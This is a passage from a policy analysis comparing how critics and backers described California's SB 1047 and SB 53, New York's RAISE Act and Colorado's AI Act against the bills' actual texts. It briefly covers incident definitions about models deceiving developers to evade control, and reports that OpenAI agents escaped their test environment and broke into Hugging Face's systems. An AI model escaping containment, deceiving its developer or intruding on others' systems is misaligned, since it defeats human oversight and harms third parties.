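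Wiener answered on May 20 that developers did not have to reduce risk to zero and could rely on reasonable steps. This fairly described their duties before release, but the stricter phrase about excluding the possibility was still in the bill, both in the exemption and in the tests that a safety protocol had to include. The June 5 amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance", which they defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". The Caltech letter came out after that definition was added, so its claim was false.

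The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had a better argument but overstated it. It pointed out that developers had to train a model to test it, but had to decide about the exemption before training. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption. But CalChamber had also concluded that the bill prevented companies "from training frontier models altogether". That was wrong, because companies could train without the exemption if they took the required precautions.

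In his letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener addressed proof only indirectly, by offering to consider clearer language for any term critics found vague. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) took up the point in its reply of August 2, complaining that legislators had said what "reasonable assurance" was not, without saying how much assurance short of certainty would be enough. The firm did not claim that the bill demanded proof. Its objection was accurate, and a company trying to write a protocol would have needed to know this.

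### Prison for honest mistakes

The June text of SB 1047 required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to include an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. But Y Combinator told its readers that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings also quotes a critic who thought the new agency could jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

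Wiener had already explained on May 20 that the bill's only criminal penalties were for perjury, which he described as intentionally lying to the government. On July 1 he called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and wrote that neither good-faith mistakes nor wrong predictions about a model were perjury. California law supports him, because the test quoted by Brookings requires that a person wilfully stated something was true while knowing it was false.

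Suppose an officer certified that a model was unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent, and a terrorist then used it to make one. The officer would not have committed perjury if they believed the statement. But a prosecutor would have had a case if the officer certified that no test had found the model giving working instructions, despite having a report on file of a test that did.

Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded the point in August, writing that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". It had publicly claimed that the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal liability", which was literally true. It also predicted that officers would have to swear to judgments about vague and unlikely dangers, that some would fear prosecution for leaving one out, and that their lawyers would pad the certificates with every risk they could think of. This prediction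 was reasonable, because companies do behave this way under other disclosure rules. Y Combinator's version misdescribed the bill on any reading of the text.

Wiener also misdescribed the bill's civil liability. He wrote on July 1 that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the June text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation that had hurt nobody, but needed harm or an imminent threat to get a court order shutting down or deleting a model. Wiener's May letter was more accurate because it listed civil penalties separately from damages for catastrophic harm.

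### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. If SB 1047 had required developers to be able to do so, nobody could lawfully have published the weights of a covered model. Y Combinator said the shutdown requirement "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, made much the same argument later in the summer.

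From February to May, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Legislators probably meant the developer, but the bill defined a person as any individual, company or other private group. Wiener wrote on May 20 that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released its model openly. He may always have intended that, but the wording left it unclear, so Brookings goes too far in calling the earlier versions unambiguous.

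The June 5 amendments replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models released under a licence that the owner did not grant "on a discretionary basis". An open licence fits that description because anybody can accept it without asking. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked the exclusion to the worries of open-model advocates. CalChamber complained that it was needlessly hard to interpret, and the privacy committee replaced it with a simpler definition, under which a full shutdown meant stopping:

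- the training of a covered model
- "a covered model"
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer"

This was easier to read but created a new ambiguity. The bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer seemed to fall outside the duty. But in ordinary language the same copy was also "a covered model", and that item had no condition about control. Wiener wrote on July 1 that the recent amendments had made the exclusion of released models "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz replied that the duty applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. The firm had a textual argument, because when legislators put a condition on one item in a list but not another, courts often assume they meant the difference. The committee's analysis supported Wiener's reading. In it, the committee told the open-source community that downloaded models would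 not contain a kill switch. A court might well have sided with Wiener, but the firm had not misdescribed the clause. In August legislators changed the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Some critics were working from older drafts of the bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), published on August 19, quotes an open letter from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open development. The group wrote that the bill covered models of "similar performance" and required developers to be able to halt "all derivative models". Legislators had deleted the performance test on June 5, and since late June the shutdown requirement had covered only derivatives under the developer's control.

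Under the August wording, no one could argue that the shutdown duty itself banned open-weight models, but they would still have been harder to release than closed ones. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop its model from enabling a catastrophe, and Brookings notes that people have stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a covered model could have helped someone build a weapon, a jury might have found it careless to publish the weights. The bill would therefore have discouraged open release of the most dangerous models, as its drafters presumably wanted, though people could only predict how many models that would affect.

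### Whether the bill covered start-ups

Li warned that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". Concern about small companies had some basis in May, when the bill set no minimum training cost and covered any model that could be expected to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, a small company might have reached that level for much less than $100 million. In his May letter, Wiener acknowledged good-faith concerns about smaller developers and said he was considering changes. The June 5 amendments deleted the performance test and added the $100 million minimum.

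After that, Wiener said flatly that start-ups were not covered. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill contained no exemption for them and that many had raised well over $100 million to train models. The firm was right about the text, since coverage depended only on what a company spent on a model, regardless of its age or number of employees. xAI, for example, was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, which passed 10^26 operations. Wiener had been more accurate in May, when he said the bill did not cover the great majority of start-ups.

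The firm also wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Until August the fine-tuning clause did lack a cost test, but its compute threshold was enormous. At the rate of 4×10^14 useful operations per second per chip:

3×10^25 ÷ (4×10^14) = 7.5×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 21 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $42 million. Prices fall, so a minimum cost was also sensible, and legislators added one of $10 million in August.

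Two of the firm's other arguments were mistaken. It claimed that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill set no threshold for derivatives. But the main duties fell on developers, and the bill defined a developer as someone who did enough training or fine-tuning to produce a covered model, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) described. A founder who spent $50,000 adapting a covered model to answer customers' emails would not have had to write a safety protocol.

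Andreessen Horowitz also cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as a sign that the fine-tuning clause would soon cover many companies. Those models had passed that figure in their original training, which had a higher threshold of 10^26. The clause covered companies that used 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and Wiener had pointed out that no publicly released model was yet large enough to be covered.

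### What the August amendments answered

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted a version of the bill to pass but proposed the change that weakened it most. In July, it offered its support if legislators moved away from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" and towards deterrence. Under the existing text, the Frontier Model Division would have issued detailed guidance on precautions, and the state could have penalised a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic had described the bill correctly and thought this was a bad way to regulate a young technology.

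Legislators agreed to much of what Anthropic had asked for. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, kept a board to approve regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the amended bill as focusing on liability after the event. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, and the final text did not limit that power to cases of harm. In a further letter that August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could now meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though it thought the audit rules and the agency's powers still allowed some enforcement before harm.

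Legislators responded most clearly to a false claim when they replaced the bill's criminal penalty for perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. After that, nobody could say that the bill threatened developers with jail. The state lost little, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and rarely win when they do. The change also addressed the more reasonable worry that company officers would be afraid to sign such documents.

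The move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" had mixed causes. Brookings thinks the false claim about proving safety probably contributed. But the complaint about vagueness was sound, and the new phrase addressed it. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, the law on compensating people for harm. Courts have applied it for centuries, so lawyers could advise developers much better on it. Brookings expected the change to increase legal certainty but make safety work somewhat less rigorous.

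The new shutdown wording and the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning both fixed real gaps in the bill. The final version also exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public-records requests, which addressed Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that competitors could use them to obtain secrets.

The amendments did not win over everyone who had read the bill. On August 19 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the changes improved the bill but that its "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. The final votes were 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, two announcements from Wiener's office. The Senate had passed an earlier and stricter version 32–1, so opposition there grew as the bill got weaker. Months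 of alarming claims may have contributed, but so may months of lobbying by companies that understood the bill.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) correctly described the bill as requiring developers and their computing providers to put "certain safeguards and policies in place". He did not call it a ban, a cap or a licence. He also repeated none of the four contested claims, and did not mention prison, proof of safety, open-weight models or start-ups.

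Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large models could give the public "a false sense of security". Researchers had made a similar criticism of the compute threshold in Biden's order. Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models is nearly the opposite of the complaint about start-ups.

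Legislators had made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's objection when they tried to reassure start-ups. They replaced the performance test with the $100 million minimum, which tied the bill more closely to size and expense. Keeping the original version might not have satisfied Newsom either, because it would still have missed a small model that was dangerous in only one field.

One passage in Newsom's veto message comes close to misdescribing the bill. He wrote that it ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. A developer would have needed a safety protocol even if customers used its model only to summarise meetings, but the bill set no standards for the summaries themselves. Its duty of care concerned mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more, and harms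 of similar gravity, and the developer would have had to assess those dangers before release. A reader could easily think that the bill regulated everyday uses of AI, though Newsom may have meant only that it covered large models whatever their use.

Newsom also rejected some of his allies' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and wrote that California might well have to act alone. These statements suggest that he did not veto the bill because he believed it threatened programmers with jail.

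Newsom may have had several unstated reasons for the veto. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The House Science Committee Democrats had sent Newsom their concerns in August. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said that the bill would have stifled innovation, a prediction about its effects.

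In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed this input while the bill could still be changed. His complaint about timing has some force, because the compute threshold had been in the bill since February, and a governor who mainly wanted a different one could have asked for it before the final vote.

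The misdescriptions could still have reached Newsom privately. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Li and other experts on AI policy, and Li had publicly made two of the contested claims. She could have repeated them to him, but this doesn't show that she did or that they affected his decision. His stated objection to size thresholds, together with opposition from large companies and members of his own party, is enough to explain the veto. The false claims had a clearer effect on the amendments, especially the removal of the perjury provision, than on the veto. Newsom promised to keep working on legislation, and a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill.

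## The disclosure laws that passed: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws mainly require the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Companies lobbied against both, but they mainly complained about cost, confidentiality and conflicting state rules, and had largely stopped talking about prison.

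### The California expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts for advice on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The report did not argue for or against any particular bill.

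The report starts from the dilemma that legislators may write useless rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof of harm. The group proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. It cited an index in which 14 major developers averaged 34% for openness about their training data and 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. It also cited tobacco and oil companies that knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public, though it did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

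Under the group's "trust but verify" approach, companies would describe their own safety practices and outsiders would be able to check them. The report therefore recommended whistleblower protection, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and legal protection for independent evaluators. It also warned that transparency alone is often insufficient. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report did not seriously discuss liability, which was central to SB 1047.

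This argument for disclosure rests on how little outsiders know about AI models. It would have been just as strong if everyone had described SB 1047 correctly.

### What SB 53 requires

In early 2025, Senator Wiener's bill contained only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure and reporting duties on July 9, three weeks after the experts' final report.

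The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a company that used 8×10^25 operations for the original run and 3×10^25 for fine-tuning would reach 1.1×10^26 and be covered. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

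| | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
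| Risks from using models internally | None required | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| False or misleading statements | Forbidden on catastrophic risk | Also forbidden on compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
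| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. According to a California State Assembly analysis, however, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

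But the company must then follow its framework. Suppose a large developer promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, then releases a model after three days. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. The company would have broken no rule if it had never promised outside testing, so a cautious lawyer might well advise it to promise less. The company can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

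A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases the model. No official has to read the report first, so the developer can post both together. A developer that already publishes a system card, the document AI companies usually use to describe a new model and its tests, can include the required information there.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

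- harm from such a catastrophe
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Companies send these reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain them through records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

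SB 53's whistleblower protections were narrowed before passage. In July, Wiener's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, promised protection for "employees and contractors". The final law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but SB 53 does not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrower coverage to late amendments.

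Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and the law creates no criminal penalties. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no civil penalty for ignoring them.

SB 53 also avoids one weakness of Biden's 2023 order, which allowed a single official to lower the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the Legislature can change them.

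SB 53 imposes disclosure and reporting duties and makes a company's published promises enforceable. It does not contain a cap, a licence or a ban on releasing models. It also does not impose a duty of care, although the Legislature wrote in its findings that public safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

### What Wiener left out, and why

SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's strongest provisions, including the duty of care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the duty to be able to shut a model down. An earlier version of SB 53 kept independent audits, starting in 2030. Legislators deleted them shortly before the final votes and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, Transformer reported. The experts' report favoured outside evaluation, so its recommendations can't explain the loss of the audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's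 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Wiener was open about the biggest change, which was dropping liability. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended one social media message about the July amendments with "No liability". After the signing, he said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that SB 1047 had been a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 was a transparency law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He had given a similar account while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), saying that his message to the governor was "we heard you" and that he had followed the path set out by the veto message and the experts.

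On the podcast, he said that opponents had described SB 1047 as "way bigger and more expansive" than it was, and that some supporters had done the same because they were putting their hopes into it. But he gave the veto and the report as his reasons for switching to transparency, not these misdescriptions.

Misdescription could still have mattered indirectly by helping to make liability unpopular. The veto message contains little evidence of that, and the companies had ample reason to oppose liability even when it was described accurately. The bill's backers also didn't seem to expect milder drafting to satisfy everyone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that some critics were "just never going to be happy".

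### How people described SB 53

At a San Francisco hacker house party after the 2024 veto, one guest told Zeff, "Thank god, AI is still legal." Opponents of SB 53 were more restrained. Transformer reported that they made their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, and that their main complaints were needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets, and a patchwork of state laws.

Developers may redact trade secrets, as well as details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the complaint about trade secrets was wrong if it meant that companies would have to publish them. Developers must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Wiener expected disputes over excessive redaction, so companies could reasonably worry that the state would challenge their judgment.

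SB 53 creates paperwork, especially the quarterly summaries on internal use. The biggest developers already published much of the other information it requires, though inconsistently. Whether the paperwork is needless depends on how valuable the information is.

A single state could do only so much about the complaint that AI rules formed a national patchwork. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on the same subject. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to go much further and treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text has no such exemption.

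Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally burden commerce between states, which is a question for a court. Critics also predicted that SB 53 would burden developers and hold back innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. None of these objections described the bill as a ban, a cap or a licence.

Some of the clearest errors came from Wiener. On the podcast he agreed that a large developer with no safety policy could comply by admitting it. But the law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and a company that published none could be fined. He was partly right, because a developer could apparently state in its framework that it does very little on each subject. He also said that companies below the revenue threshold must publish a summary of their safety policy, but they need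 only publish basic facts about each model. He made both mistakes after the signing, so they can't have helped the bill pass.

Two differences could explain why the debate was calmer in 2025. SB 53 had no perjury clause, shutdown duty or rule on dangerous releases for critics to misread. It was also much less of a threat to companies. Anthropic endorsed it, Meta called it a step in the right direction, and start-ups took less notice because it was aimed at the largest developers. Wiener removed the provisions critics could misdescribe and the main reasons for opposing the bill at the same time, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered more.

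### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still a small bill about whistleblowers and computing. The version they passed went further than SB 53 ever did. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, forbade them to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would have been accurate to say the bill could prohibit a model's release, though size alone would not have made a model unlawful.

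Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. Technology companies lobbied her, and she proposed cutting it back. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she agreed to sign the original in return for a promise that legislators would amend it in the new year. This arrangement is common in New York, where such changes are called chapter amendments. The New York Law Journal (2025) described it as an alternative to a veto and said Hochul had used it actively.

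Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and its amendments on March 27, 2026. For the three months in between, the signed text was stricter than the law expected to take effect. A critic who attacked the $10 million fines in January would have been quoting the signed text correctly, even though Hochul and the legislators had already agreed to reduce the fines.

In a memorandum accompanying the December signing, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism was fair, because the bill made the legality of a release depend on whether a risk was "unreasonable". She also wanted New York to match California, and said that the two states now had "a unified benchmark", as Andrews reported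 for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. These objections and the lobbying are enough to explain the changes. Her stated reasons do not include the belief that the bill capped models or threatened programmers with prison.

The amended act copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and its definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, while all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

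New York is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless lives are in imminent danger. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registering only identifies a company to the office, though someone skimming the law might mistake it for getting a licence. A prediction that registration will turn into licensing is easier to defend than a claim that it already is licensing, because the department already licenses banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules under the act as broad.

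### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan in 2026. In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed his bill, he became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had launched that summer with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

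The group described the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China, and accused Bores of handcuffing the country's ability to lead in AI. These are predictions about the law's effects. "Handcuffing" is a figure of speech that may make the law sound harsher than it was, but the group did not invent a clause to support it. The patchwork argument weakened in March, when New York brought its law close to California's.

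Its best-known advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software helps the federal government enforce immigration law. Bores said he had left the company over that work. Manhattan Democrats were much more likely to care about immigration raids than about the RAISE Act's deadlines for incident reports.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups linked to Anthropic spent more than that to support him. He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, by about four percentage points.

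That small margin would have vanished if two in every hundred voters had switched from the winner to Bores, and many things can shift that many votes. The race was crowded, both sides' advertising may have won or lost votes, and the attacks brought Bores publicity. Showing that the campaign against him decided the result would require evidence of what changed voters' minds, or a similar race without the money. Even that would not show that a misdescription of the RAISE Act defeated him, because the best-known attacks did not describe the act.

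The result also cannot explain what is in the law, because Hochul and the legislators had settled the amendments six months before the vote. The threat of a campaign could have influenced them earlier, but the lobbying over the bill began well before Leading the Future chose its target.

The race shows that opponents of AI regulation were willing to spend millions against the sponsor of what had become mostly a disclosure law. Other legislators could draw a lesson from that whether or not the advertisements worked. The subject of the advertisements also suggests that Leading the Future did not think attacking the RAISE Act was the best way to beat its sponsor.

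### Where the two laws stand in late 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and defines a reportable incident narrowly. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is a reportable incident only if the model also deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original, stronger bill.

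Other critics thought SB 53 too weak from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

Newsom has since returned to some of the ideas in the bill he vetoed. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) that California's Attorney General and a state senator have proposed a bill to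 slow AI development with "speed limits". Hochul has said that New York could require a kill switch too, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

Anyone who predicted in 2025 that disclosure would lead to demands for stronger rules was therefore right. The Legislature itself warned in SB 53's findings that "additional legislation may be needed" as smaller developers' models become more dangerous. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy. But the year's break-ins by AI agents would probably have led to demands for stronger rules even if SB 53 had never passed.

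Illinois has also enacted a similar disclosure law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York is still preparing for the RAISE Act's duties, which begin on January 1, 2027, so no company can have broken them yet. The state's new office opened the registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

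The federal government may be a greater threat to these laws than the companies they cover. The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, and Moses lists California's among the task force's targets. Congress could also preempt SB 53, and section 5 of the act already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

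## State laws the White House opposed: Colorado's AI Act and Utah's transparency bill

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws of very different legal force. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, put a duty of care on businesses that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Utah's HB 286, from early 2026, would mainly have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California's SB 53 does. The milder Utah bill did not have an easier time. It died without a final vote in either chamber, while Colorado's legislators replaced their act with a weaker one sponsored by members of both parties.

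### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, regardless of model size. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about someone's education, employment, finances, housing, health care, insurance, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems, and the "deployers" that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

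Colorado's AI Act would have covered, for example, a Denver retailer with 200 employees that bought software to rank job applicants. The software company would have had to give the retailer documents on the software's training data, limitations and tests for bias, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. The retailer would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's impact every year, and tell applicants about the software before using it. Rejected applicants would have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data about themselves, and an appeal, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. Either company would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general after discovering that the software had discriminated. A retailer with fewer than 50 employees could usually have skipped the programme and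 the assessments, but not the notices.

Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the act. If a company had done the required paperwork, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The act combined disclosure and reporting duties with a duty of care. It did not ban any type of AI system or require anyone to get a licence.

### Two years of delay and a two-week replacement

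Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it. According to the National Law Review, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 they postponed the start to June 30, 2026, the only change they could agree on, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims in the suit, including that the act compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado and was too vague to follow. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Three days later a federal court issued an order against enforcement, which Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) calls a temporary restraining order. Legislators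 introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps most of what the 2024 act gave consumers but drops most of what it required companies to do internally.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Dropped |
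| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Public statements about high-risk systems | Required of developers and most deployers | Dropped |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Required unless obvious | Dropped |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, testing and safeguards | Kept, without the details of bias testing |
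| Notice before a decision | Directly to the consumer where possible | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons | Kept as a description of the decision and the technology's role in it |
| Correction of data and human review | Review if technically feasible | Kept, with review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework | 60 days after a warning, in most cases, until 2030 |

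The replacement also requires companies to keep records for three years and sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases brought under older laws, which still apply. In effect, Colorado no longer requires companies to prevent discrimination in advance, and instead requires them to tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the results. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

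The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the old duties were still law after June 30, 2026. They had little practical force because only Attorney General Phil Weiser could enforce them, and he had confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

The lawsuit and the court order probably hurried legislators, who passed the replacement in nine days after failing to settle the issue for two years, though the approaching start date also gave them a reason to hurry. Support for the replacement extended beyond the act's opponents. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws, and Colorado General Assembly (2026) committee records list the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union among the witnesses who supported the new one.

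### Whether opponents misdescribed the Colorado act

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's was the only one it singled out. The order describes "a new Colorado law banning 'algorithmic discrimination'" and warns that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

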